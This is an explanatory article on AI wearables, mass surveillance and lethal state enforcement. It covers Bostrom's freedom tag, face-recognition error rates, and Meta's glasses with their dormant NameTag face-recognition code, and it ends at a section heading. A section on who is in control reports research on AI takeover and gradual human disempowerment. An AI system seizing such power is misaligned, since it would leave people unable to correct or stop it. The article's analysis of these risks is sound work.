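# AI Wearables, State Surveillance and Lethal Enforcement

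## The scenario and what it would require

An AI wearable is a body-worn device, such as glasses or a pendant, that sends data from its camera, microphone or other sensors to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Companies sell these devices for taking photographs, transcribing meetings and answering questions about what the wearer is looking at. In the scenario considered here, most people in a country wear or carry a device that records what they say, what they do and where they go. An AI system interprets the recordings for the state, which punishes or kills people based on the results.

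The scenario as a whole is speculative, though parts of it exist. It would be a form of mass surveillance, which monitors a whole population rather than named suspects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called one version of the wearable the "freedom tag", and some writers now expect something similar without any special device. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay of July 2026, forecasts systems that detect a person shoplifting, littering or jaywalking, record it in the person's government file and alert the authorities at once. The essay describes the harms as instant fines and a general fear of stepping out of line, and does not discuss killing.

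In this imagined example of the full scenario, a mechanic at a bus depot puts on her glasses at six because the depot gate will not open without them. On the tram, a colleague makes a joke about the interior minister and she laughs. The microphone in her glasses picks this up, and a language model records it as a line of text under both their names. At lunch she stops for eleven minutes to talk to someone outside a building where an illegal prayer group meets. Her watch logs a faster pulse when a police van goes by. None of this means much, but her cousin left the country last spring, and that afternoon a ministry program combines his departure with the joke and the lunchtime stop and puts her on a list. An officer with three hundred names to review approves hers in a few seconds, and at seven two men are waiting at the depot gate.

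### The five links

The scenario can happen only if five steps all work in sequence: wearing the device, access to its data, interpretation of that data, the decision to act, and enforcement.

Wearing means that most people have the device on them for most of the day. If only enthusiasts bought the glasses, the ministry would miss much of the population. Smartphones have already spread this far in some countries. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a ruling on phone location data, puts ownership at 91% of Americans. But a phone in a pocket records less than a camera on the face. The state could also manage with fewer wearers if the devices had cameras, because glasses record whoever stands in front of them, including people who refuse to wear a pair.

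Access means that the state gets the data. A device that records everything but sends nothing to the state breaks the chain here. A state can order a company to hand data over, break into the device, or run the system itself. It can also pay a data broker, a company that collects personal data from apps and other sources and sells it, sometimes to governments. Often the data was collected for a harmless reason. Using data or a system for a purpose other than the original one is called function creep. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in use in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It identified the takeover of administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment as one of the features that enabled authoritarian practices.

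The scenario needs AI for interpretation, or making sense of the data, because there would be too much sound for people to listen to. In a country of 50 million people, if everyone wore a microphone for sixteen hours a day, they would produce 800 million hours of sound daily. The state would need 100 million listeners working eight-hour shifts, twice the country's population. Schneier on Security points out that computers have long been able to track locations, contacts and spending. Understanding conversations used to take human analysts, but AI now automates that work.

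Decision means that someone or something picks a person out. A state could collect transcripts without ever doing this. An official can make the choice, a rule can automatically list everyone who scores above a threshold, or software can propose names for a person to approve. Human review, in which a person checks what a system has flagged before anyone acts on it, is the obvious safeguard, but it depends on the reviewer actually checking. Sania and colleagues identified weak compliance by users as one of the enabling features, and it left human oversight of a system with no effect.

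Enforcement means that the state can punish or kill the person it has picked. The chain fails if the state cannot reach the people it flags, just as it fails if the device reports nothing. The mechanic's cousin, for example, may be on every list the ministry keeps, but he lives abroad. People do most of the work of enforcement, which is one reason rulers have needed human helpers, and those helpers can refuse. Machines have taken on a little of this work. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes Chinese police robots that scan public places for wanted people and follow anyone they find until officers arrive. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, would combine decision and enforcement in one step.

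The following sections examine real cases and proposals, each of which illustrates one or more of these links. They apply all five questions to each, including those its critics and defenders have not addressed.

### What the devices record

CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium of positions from the G7 countries' data protection authorities, including CNIL, the French authority, describes several kinds of smart glasses. Basic models play music and take calls, mostly without AI. Standard consumer models add a voice assistant and often a camera, and augmented-reality models add a screen that shows the wearer messages or video. Depending on the model, the glasses can contain cameras, microphones, satellite positioning (GPS), accelerometers, which register movement, and gyroscopes, which register rotation. Phones have much the same sensors. Watches and fitness trackers also measure heart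 rate, activity and sleep. AI pendants and wristbands are mainly for capturing conversations. Tech Policy Press' *Who Really Controls Your Digital Likeness in the Age of AI Wearables?* reports that the maker of one wristband, Bee, advertises that it turns conversations and locations into summaries and reminders.

Such a device could still monitor its wearer with the camera covered. CNIL notes that accelerometer or gyroscope readings are enough to infer a wearer's mood, state of health or driving habits, and the wearer may not know this is possible.

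Some of the most useful data is metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content, such as who called whom, when and from where. If a person calls a clinic, then a lawyer, then a journalist, all within an hour, someone who sees the list of calls could guess what they were about without listening to them. A computer can search millions of such lists quickly.

Location data works in a similar way, and the *Chatrie* ruling describes how precise it can be. The case arose from a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, when Google kept a Location History for users who had switched it on, more than 500 million people worldwide. The service combined GPS with signals from nearby Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and phone masts, and logged the phone's position about every two minutes, or 720 times a day on average. It could place the phone within 20 metres and estimate which floor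 of a building it was on. Phone companies' mast records were much coarser, with about 101 points a day, each locating the phone only to an area between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

With a database like that, police can start with a place and time and find out who was there. In the robbery case they had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank during the half hour before and the half hour after. After two rounds of narrowing, Google gave them three names. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining the data was a search under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It reasoned that even a short stretch of location data can expose a person's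 family, political, religious and sexual ties. It did not decide whether this warrant was valid.

### Where the data goes

The state's ability to obtain a recording depends heavily on where it is stored. With cloud processing, the device sends data over the internet to a company's servers, which store or analyse it and send back the result. This makes little visible difference to the user but a large one to an investigator, because a single order to one company can reach the data of millions of people.

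On-device processing keeps the work on the phone, watch or glasses. *TechSonar Report 2025* (2024), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists its advantages as faster responses, less data to transmit and, ideally, only one copy of the personal data. It also lists drawbacks. Small devices have little storage, and heavy AI work drains their batteries, which gives makers a reason to send the harder tasks elsewhere. Smart glasses can usually rely on a phone as well. In a public warning of 29 June 2026, CNIL described them as connected to the wearer's phone, often through an app, so a recording may pass through several places before it is stored.

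Google's Location History is an example of a broken access link. In July 2025 Google moved this data from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. But many other apps still collect their users' locations, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out. Its example is Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep location data.

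On-device processing also does not guarantee that data stays on the device. The EDPS warns that software can build a profile of the user locally and then pass it to a data broker. A state could similarly use glasses that transcribed every conversation locally and sent the police a short alert only when certain words came up. This would keep nearly all of the audio private and still complete the access link.

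### How software puts a name to a face

Face recognition software turns a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces to find a name. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a British test of software for police use, describes the steps. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe image. The software scores its similarity to every picture in a reference database and lists the best matches, usually only those above a threshold. An officer then judges whether any of them is the right person.

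The threshold governs two kinds of error. If it is low, the software wrongly matches people who are not in the database (false positives). If it is high, the software misses people who are in the database. The laboratory ran the software against about 180,000 reference images. At thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on the software's own scale, it made no errors of either kind. At 2010, 5% of searches for people not in the database produced a false match. The rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. At 7727, the software found 95% of the people it should have found, but only 90.2% of Black women.

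Those conditions were favorable. The probe images showed 401 people who had agreed to take part, and the photographs were mostly sharp and well framed. Frames from a stranger's moving glasses would often be worse, and the laboratory notes that a change in image quality may require a different threshold. If a network of wearables ran a million searches a day on people who were not in the database, a false positive rate of 5% would produce 50,000 false matches a day, and a rate of 0.1% would still produce 1,000. Police can interview and release a wrongly flagged person, but the error cannot be corrected if the system leads to that person being killed.

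### Who is in control

None of this settles who would be running the system, and discussions of AI and state power often blur three different answers.

The most familiar possibility is that people rule and use AI as a tool. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a tiny group that makes all the important decisions because it commands a huge AI workforce. Tokson describes the extreme case, in which one person dominates an area without any human allies by controlling an automated police force.

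People might also rule only in name while AI makes most decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a state where elections continue and politicians sign the laws, but AI systems advise on what to pass, draft the text and explain existing law. Officials who tried to review the systems' work might need still more AI to do it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts the same shift in armed forces, as operations become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. Delegating decisions to machines does not by itself reduce people to ruling in name only, because people delegate all the time and keep the power to change the rules, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses. It reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic means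 of getting it back.

In the remaining version, an AI system itself holds control. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines AI takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. Government offices and uniformed forces might still exist, but no person's orders would have any effect.

The mechanic at the depot gate could not tell which of these arrangements she was living under. They differ in who could call the two men off. A ruler who uses AI as a tool could do it with a single order. A minister who governs in name only would have the authority, but might never learn there was anything to question. If an AI held control, nobody could call them off.

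80,000 Hours sees no clear line between human and AI concentrations of power and expects many scenarios to involve both. Rose Hadshar, who wrote its profile on the subject, reports in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that some people treat human and AI takeover as separate risks, while others regard them as forms of the same thing. The two can also work against each other. The profile notes that a would-be ruler who suspects the AI might turn on its owner has a reason not to use it to seize power.

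## Bostrom's freedom tag

The freedom tag is an imaginary surveillance device that everyone would have to wear. Nick Bostrom used it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to show how closely states might have to watch their citizens if some future technology let almost anyone destroy a city. In his account, the surveillance is meant to save lives, but he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder that a government could use the same equipment for other purposes.

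### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far more by luck than by careful technology policy.

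Bostrom's main example changes one fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible. Such a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. Governments could have banned glass and seized batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs.

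The threat of punishment would stop most people from using such a bomb, but not those Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would act to destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them destroyed a city, civilization could not survive, so states would have to stop nearly all of them in advance. Because nobody knows who they are, Bostrom's argument leads to surveillance of everyone.

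The vulnerable world hypothesis, the general form of this worry, holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people bent on destruction. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

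Besides easily made bombs, Bostrom considers technologies that could reward the state that strikes first, lead billions of people to do small harms that add up, or cause a disaster by accident. The tag does little to prevent a first strike, and he suspects that stronger domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse, so he also wants effective global governance. If a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, he argues, the world could not accept even one country that refused to monitor its citizens, whatever its constitution said about privacy.

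### How the tag works

Bostrom describes the system in a vignette called "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears the tag around their neck. It has microphones and cameras that point in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and audio to the cloud. AI interprets the recordings in real time, classifying what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

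When the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" watches the video on several screens and listens through headphones. The officer can speak to the wearer over an audio link, perhaps to ask for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a rapid response police unit or a drone to investigate. In a small fraction of cases, the wearer ignores repeated warnings and carries on, and may then be arrested or face "other suitable penalties".

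People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the space, as they do in most buildings and vehicles. To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In his notes, Bostrom adds that glasses could replace the necklace and that some versions could benefit the wearer. The state could also send an anonymous version of a suspicious feed to 100 random citizens, and pass the full version to the authorities if at least ten voted to investigate.

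All five links are present. The law requires people to wear the tag, and the tag is designed to give the authorities access to its data. They would not need to break encrypted messages, because the cameras would record whatever people typed and read on their screens. AI interprets the data, a human officer decides what to do, and police do most of the enforcement.

The vignette does not mention killing, and its drone only investigates. Earlier in the paper, however, Bostrom imagines the world of easy nuclear bombs, where the state harshly punishes anyone who possesses the banned materials, "such as by on-the-spot execution". Someone about to set off a bomb would leave no time for repeated warnings. A state that built the tag for its original purpose would therefore have a strong reason to give its officers a way to stop a wearer at once, though Bostrom does not draw that conclusion.

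In another note, Bostrom considers rulers who would kill a large part of their own population to keep power. At present this would usually set off revolts and wreck the economy. An AI police force that could put down any resistance, and robots that could replace workers, would weaken both deterrents. He adds that they would probably also weaken the motive, since such a ruler could stay in power without mass killing and could afford a high standard of living for everyone. This is less reassuring for the few people whom a system picks out as opponents, because killing them would barely harm the economy.

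### Two ways to get there

Bostrom describes two political routes to the tag. In the slower one, surveillance grows gradually as collecting and analysing information becomes easier each year and people accept it because it is convenient. The drivers he lists include consumer apps, targeted advertising, the wish to prevent child abuse and small-scale terrorism, and authoritarian governments' desire to suppress their opponents. Eventually a country comes so close to full surveillance that "one more turn of the screw" completes it. Meta's glasses and other AI devices that people buy for themselves would fit this route, since people wear the cameras without being ordered to.

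The faster route is a crash programme, in which frightened governments rush to build universal surveillance after some easy means of mass destruction becomes obvious, perhaps through an attack. Bostrom expects the public would widely support the tag after a few major cities were destroyed. He is less sure that anyone would act on a danger without such a warning.

Bostrom recommends neither route. He writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance. He claims that the hypothesis provides one reason in favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This reason supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, and does not support policing opinions.

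### What it would cost

Bostrom argues that falling prices for cameras, data transmission, storage and computing, together with better AI, may soon make the system affordable. He writes that if monitoring one person cost about US$140 a year, the whole world could be monitored continuously for less than 1% of world gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Sania and colleagues likewise describe a dramatic reduction in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance.

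In 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the tags would have cost about $1.08 trillion. Bostrom's claim that this is less than 1% of the world economy holds at purchasing-power parity, which allows for a dollar buying more in some countries than in others, but narrowly fails at market exchange rates. The World Bank put the world economy of 2019 at $133 trillion at purchasing-power parity, and the tags would have cost 0.8% of that. At market rates the total was $87.8 trillion, according to World Bank data in Stonenews.eu's *The $88 Trillion World Economy in One Chart*, and the tags would have cost 1.2%. Using the $86 trillion in the World Economic Forum's *The $86 trillion world economy* (2019), the latest total when Bostrom's paper came out, makes almost no difference. For the claim to hold at market rates, the price would have to drop to about $114 a person.

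The $140 figure is the weaker part of the claim. Bostrom offers it as an example of a price the system might reach and gives no breakdown. That sum would have to cover the device, the network, the computing and the officers. World output per person in 2019 was about $11,400 at market rates. If officers earned that much and there was one for every 100 wearers, their wages alone would come to $114 per wearer. With one officer for every 1,000 wearers, wages would drop to about $11 per wearer, but software would have to do nearly all the watching.

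A single state would need to pay only for tagging its own population. In a country that produces $60,000 per person each year, $140 is 0.2% of output, compared with 14% in a country that produces $1,000 per person. Rich countries could therefore afford the tag long before poor ones. This would be bad for their citizens under a cruel government, and the tag would be of little use against a plotter living in another country.

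Bostrom adds that, at $140, the system would probably save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. The financial case therefore already includes function creep, since the saving depends on governments using the tag from the start to catch burglars and other ordinary criminals, though they had justified it by the threat of destroyed cities.

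### A hundred innocent people for each plotter

Plotters are so rare that even very accurate software would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 8 billion people wear the tag and 8,000 of them are planning to destroy a city, which matches Bostrom's figure of one in a million. If the software catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 7,920 plotters and about 800,000 innocent people, or roughly 100 innocent people for every plotter.

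The same result follows from a standard formula. Let *b* be the share of plotters in the population, *s* the share of plotters that the software catches, and *f* the share of innocent people that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is then *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With *b* at one in a million, *s* at 0.99 and *f* at one in 10,000, this chance is just under 1%. Catching more plotters barely changes it, since *s* is already close to its maximum. The result depends mainly on how *f* compares with *b*. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. To flag no more innocent people than plotters, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in a million.

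These figures count each person once. If the software made mistakes at the same rate every day, it would raise about 292 million false alarms a year, many of them about the same people. A low error rate would also be hard to achieve for some weapons. Bostrom notes that whether such surveillance is feasible depends partly on whether software can distinguish preparing a weapon from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. If a bomb required only glass, metal and a battery, the software might mistake a man repairing a torch by a window for someone making a bomb.

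Bostrom discusses a similar ratio. He suggests that without universal monitoring, a state might lock people up whenever unreliable indicators gave them more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. He is predicting this reaction, not endorsing the policy. In the example above, the policy would imprison about 800,000 innocent people and leave 80 plotters free.

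The tag's own procedure is milder, because a flag leads first to an officer. If the officers cleared 95% of the innocent people and correctly confirmed 95% of the plotters, 40,000 innocent people and 7,524 plotters would remain, a ratio of about five to one. If the penalty were death, 40,000 innocent people would be killed even with this review. The officers would also have let 396 plotters go, on top of the 80 that the software missed. If any of those 476 could destroy a city, the officers would be under great pressure to confirm doubtful cases. The example also assumes that officers and software make unrelated mistakes, but the man with the torch might fool both.

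### Is mass destruction getting easier?

Some critics question the danger that the tag is meant to prevent. Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups and individuals can do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do, partly because the heaviest weapons need large support teams.

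Bostrom could answer that a trend is weak evidence about an invention nobody has made yet. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) illustrates this with an imaginary planet. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating lie everywhere like sand. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a very hot spark, any one of them could set the planet alight, because burning magnesium can take the oxygen it needs from carbon dioxide. Nothing in their history would have warned them. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example shows only that such a world is conceivable.

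This leaves the size of the danger unknown, which matters for Bostrom's argument. If the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, someone who thinks black balls very unlikely has little reason to accept the tag. Hanson adds that extreme cases make a poor basis for policy. It is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an unlikely disaster that more government would cause. If AI could make total control permanent, as some argue, that would be a disaster of the second kind. Bostrom says almost nothing about such dangers, on the grounds that they are already well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should also look for new dangers.

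### Who would watch the watchers?

A government that can prevent catastrophes may prefer to use its power to stay in office, since a system that can find a bomb-maker can also find the organiser of a protest with almost no extra effort. People who wanted to do great harm but could no longer prepare it in private would have a reason to seek jobs inside the monitoring stations. Spreading the system to every country would leave plotters no unmonitored place to escape to, but it would also put everyone under the power of the same institution.

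Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who felt that all their words were on the record might become guarded and bland. His remedy is "structured transparency", a design in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information they legitimately need. Cryptography could enforce some of these limits. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

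Nielsen takes a similar view, although he doubts that the tag's benefits would be worth living under Big Brother and suspects that there are other ways out. He asks whether engineers could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. He is somewhat encouraged that companies like Apple seem to have done individuals relatively little harm, even though Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. The comparison is a weak guide to what a state would do because, as Nielsen says, Apple has no power of life and death over him, whereas the tag's operators might have that power.

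### Fewer plotters instead of more cameras

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes two steps governments could take before resorting to the tag. They could map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers would know roughly where the black balls lie and could avoid them. They could also try to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He argues that totalitarianism produces many such people, and names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, the tag could increase the danger it was meant to contain, since harsher surveillance would radicalise more people, which would then seem to justify even harsher surveillance. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, and Ćirković calls for more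 research.

Bostrom's paper already contains a reply to the second proposal. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. It might take one, ten, a hundred or several thousand, and he treats each of these scales as about equally likely. A group of 8,000 who all got the weapon and used it would cause disaster if the number required were 8,000 or fewer, a range that spans about 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the group to 4,000 would remove only 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 8% of the risk. Removing nine in ten would cut the risk by only about a quarter.

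The calculation depends on the assumption that one attacker is about as likely to be enough as several thousand. Ćirković thinks an attack would probably require a minimum number of people, who would also have to coordinate. In that case, reducing the number of potential attackers would help more. He also points out that a partial reduction could buy time.

### Building it before anyone needs it

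Most people who dislike the tag would prefer to wait until a specific danger appears. Bostrom objects that this could be too late. A reliable system would take many years to build, while a blogger might publish instructions for a new weapon tomorrow, leaving governments hours or days to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", available to whoever next controlled the system, and quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle. Still, he argues that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous project launched in a panic.

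Bostrom also describes smaller steps. A state could require the tag only for people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". Most people would not have to wear one, but the system would miss any plotter the authorities did not already suspect. Governments could also take measures that need no tag, such as monitoring scientists in high-risk biology laboratories, running background checks on staff, and making suppliers of biological materials verify their customers. Bostrom suggests starting with steps like these, but warns that they would protect against only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

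## Meta's glasses and other AI devices people buy

Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, sells the best-known AI wearables, which are glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. They look much like ordinary glasses, and people use them to take photographs, make calls, play music and ask questions of an assistant called Meta AI. People buy them by choice, as in Bostrom's slower route to the freedom tag.

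### What the glasses record and who can see it

Meta advertises five microphones and "3K" video, which is sharper than standard high definition. Where a recording goes depends on what the wearer does with it. A photo or video for the wearer's own gallery stays on the glasses until the wearer imports it to a phone. Meta (2026) says "You, and only you" can see these photos and videos, unless the wearer chooses to share them.

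Using Meta AI counts as sharing. Contractors may review what wearers submit to it, according to Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*. A Swedish investigation reported that reviewers had seen financial information, as well as people changing clothes, using the bathroom and engaging in intimate activity. Meta says it takes steps to filter the material and keep identifying details from reviewers.

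Meta also stores what people say to Meta AI, with any background sound, for up to a year by default, according to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025). Trained staff review recordings to improve the product, and Meta alters the pitch of the voices they hear. If the glasses start listening by mistake, Meta stores that recording and deletes it within 90 days of detecting the error. Wearers can delete their recordings sooner in the app.

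These arrangements affect how easily a state could get the data. Police would need a person's phone or glasses to see their gallery, but could get the stored voice recordings of many wearers with a single order to Meta. Those recordings cover only the moments when someone was using the assistant or when it was activated by mistake, while the freedom tag would upload everything.

Other makers' glasses also depend on distant servers. The Dutch Data Protection Authority tested six pairs of AI camera glasses in September and October 2026. All the AI features it examined sent data to external servers, mostly outside the European Union, according to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026). One pair sent data to a server in China, although the app's privacy statement named Singapore. The makers did not tell users which companies ended up with their data. The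 authority has not named the brands.

### What the recording light signals

Each pair of Meta's glasses has a small white light on the front that blinks briefly for a photograph and throughout a video. Wearers have no switch to turn it off. From the second generation onwards, the glasses disable the camera if they detect that something is covering the light. Some owners then altered or destroyed the light instead of taping over it. In July 2026, Meta announced an update that also disables the camera when the light has been tampered with in these ways (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

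The camera on Meta's glasses can be on while the light is off, even if nobody has tampered with the glasses, so bystanders could easily be misled. Meta says the light blinks when the wearer captures something "for your gallery". Biometric Update points out that this does not cover everything the camera and microphones might do for an AI service. *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the AI can use the camera to analyse the surroundings without turning on the light.

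Many people would miss or misunderstand the light anyway. HateAid, a German campaign group, found that 61% of adults did not recognise it as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). HateAid has a stake in the result because it wants a German sales ban on one of Meta's models, but the Dutch tests also suggest that the light is easy to miss. Only one of the six pairs had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions, and all but one kept recording after testers covered the light. Because the brands are secret, the tests neither confirm nor refute Meta's claim about its own camera.

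The Financial Times reported in July that Meta was developing a prototype of "super sensing" glasses, which would collect sound continuously and take a photograph every few seconds. At one picture every five seconds, the glasses would take 11,520 in a sixteen-hour day. The wearer could then ask where they had left their keys or what someone had said that morning. Meta's executives reportedly considered leaving the indicator light off during this collection, and the glasses might upload extracted information instead of the raw pictures and sound. Meta has not announced plans to sell them.

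Uploading only the extracted information would reduce some privacy risks. But a searchable list of whom the wearer met, where, and what they talked about would be more useful than raw video to a state looking for dissidents, and much cheaper to store.

### Seven million pairs and eight billion people

People bought more than seven million pairs of Meta's smart glasses worldwide in 2025, according to a Meta figure reported in Politis' *AI Smart Glasses*. Google's first attempt, in 2013, lasted only seven months on the British market.

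The seven million pairs sold worldwide in 2025 are enough for about one in 1,100 of the roughly 8 billion people a worldwide freedom tag would have to cover. If sales doubled every year, the running total would pass 8 billion in 2035, but few products double their sales for ten years in a row, and many buyers would only be replacing an old pair. A single state would need far fewer, but a country of 50 million people would still need about seven times the number sold worldwide in 2025.

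A state would need fewer glasses to see people briefly than to follow each of them all day. Suppose one person in 100 wears a pair with the cameras always on, and someone comes within view of 200 randomly chosen people in a day. The chance that at least one of the 200 wears a pair is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If one person in 1,000 wears a pair, the chance falls to 18%. These glimpses would be brief, and without face recognition most would have no name attached.

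### The Harvard demonstration

In 2024 two Harvard students built a system to identify people seen through Ray-Ban Meta glasses. It streamed images from the glasses to software that picked out faces, and searched for each face on PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of the same person online. It then used public sources to find the person's name, address and telephone number.

Two students could do this because other people had already built the difficult parts. The glasses were a consumer product, PimEyes did the face recognition, and the personal details were already public. The students mainly had to connect existing services, and they did not need a police database or a new kind of camera. A successful demonstration is not enough to tell how often such a system would name the wrong person, and the system would fail for people with no pictures online. A state that keeps passport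 or driving licence photographs would have pictures of more people.

Meta responded that the same software could work with almost any camera. Critics replied that people notice a stranger holding up a phone but not one wearing glasses. Both points are right, but Meta's matters more for a state, which could connect the same kind of search to street cameras.

### NameTag

Meta was meanwhile working on its own face recognition. In early June 2026, WIRED reported that the Meta AI app, which wearers use with their glasses, contained unreleased code for a feature known internally as NameTag. The app was on 50 million phones and had contained the code since January, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, confirmed the finding by examining the code without running it.

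Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, went further and ran the pipeline. The first of its three AI models found a face in an image, the second cropped and straightened it, and the third turned it into a faceprint, a list of 2,048 numbers. The app then compared this list with the faceprints in a database on the phone.

The app compared faceprints using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For faceprints *a* and *b*, it is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), where *a*·*b* means multiplying each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adding the results. The app scaled every faceprint to a length of 1, so the denominator is 1 and the score is *a*·*b*. Two pictures of the same person should score close to 1, much higher than pictures of different people.

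Buchodi tested the system with a photograph of the philosopher Michel Foucault. When the database was empty, the app found no match and saved the cropped face and its faceprint in a folder called "NameTagsPending", where they remained after the phone restarted. After Buchodi added one faceprint to the database, the phone displayed the alert "Person recognized" with Foucault's name. Buchodi notes that a company would keep such files if it wanted to identify faces once it had names for them.

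Each faceprint took up 8,192 bytes, so a million would need about 8 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. A government that could add its own list to such a database could use the glasses to look for a million wanted people without uploading any video. Nobody has reported Meta or any government doing this.

EFF described the code as "present and active, though not yet exposed to consumers". Buchodi was rightly more cautious. The test worked because Buchodi fed a photograph straight into the software. On an ordinary account the feature did not appear, and the screen that the alert should have opened was missing. The database belonged to a system designed to receive data from Meta, but Buchodi never saw Meta send any faces to it.

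Meta first said it was still only exploring the technology, according to Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026). An update on 5 June then removed the recognition models, the databases and the code for the alerts. The Next Web reports that Meta denied the update was connected to WIRED's story of the day before and maintained that it had made no final decision about face recognition. According to EFF, Meta would not tell WIRED whether NameTag might return or what had happened to any data from internal tests.

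Meta had reason to be careful, having paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over face recognition on photographs that people posted to its platform and $1.4 billion to settle a case brought by Texas over facial data. But it has not clearly given up on face recognition. Biometric Update reports that the app also contained dormant code from Rank One Computing, which supplies face recognition to the U.S. Marshals Service, and that Meta's licence for this technology remained active after the company removed the code.

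Meta added NameTag to phones and then removed it through app updates, without owners having to buy anything or agree to the change. Glasses that people already own could therefore gain face recognition later, a simple case of function creep.

### Pendants, pins and cameras that record all day

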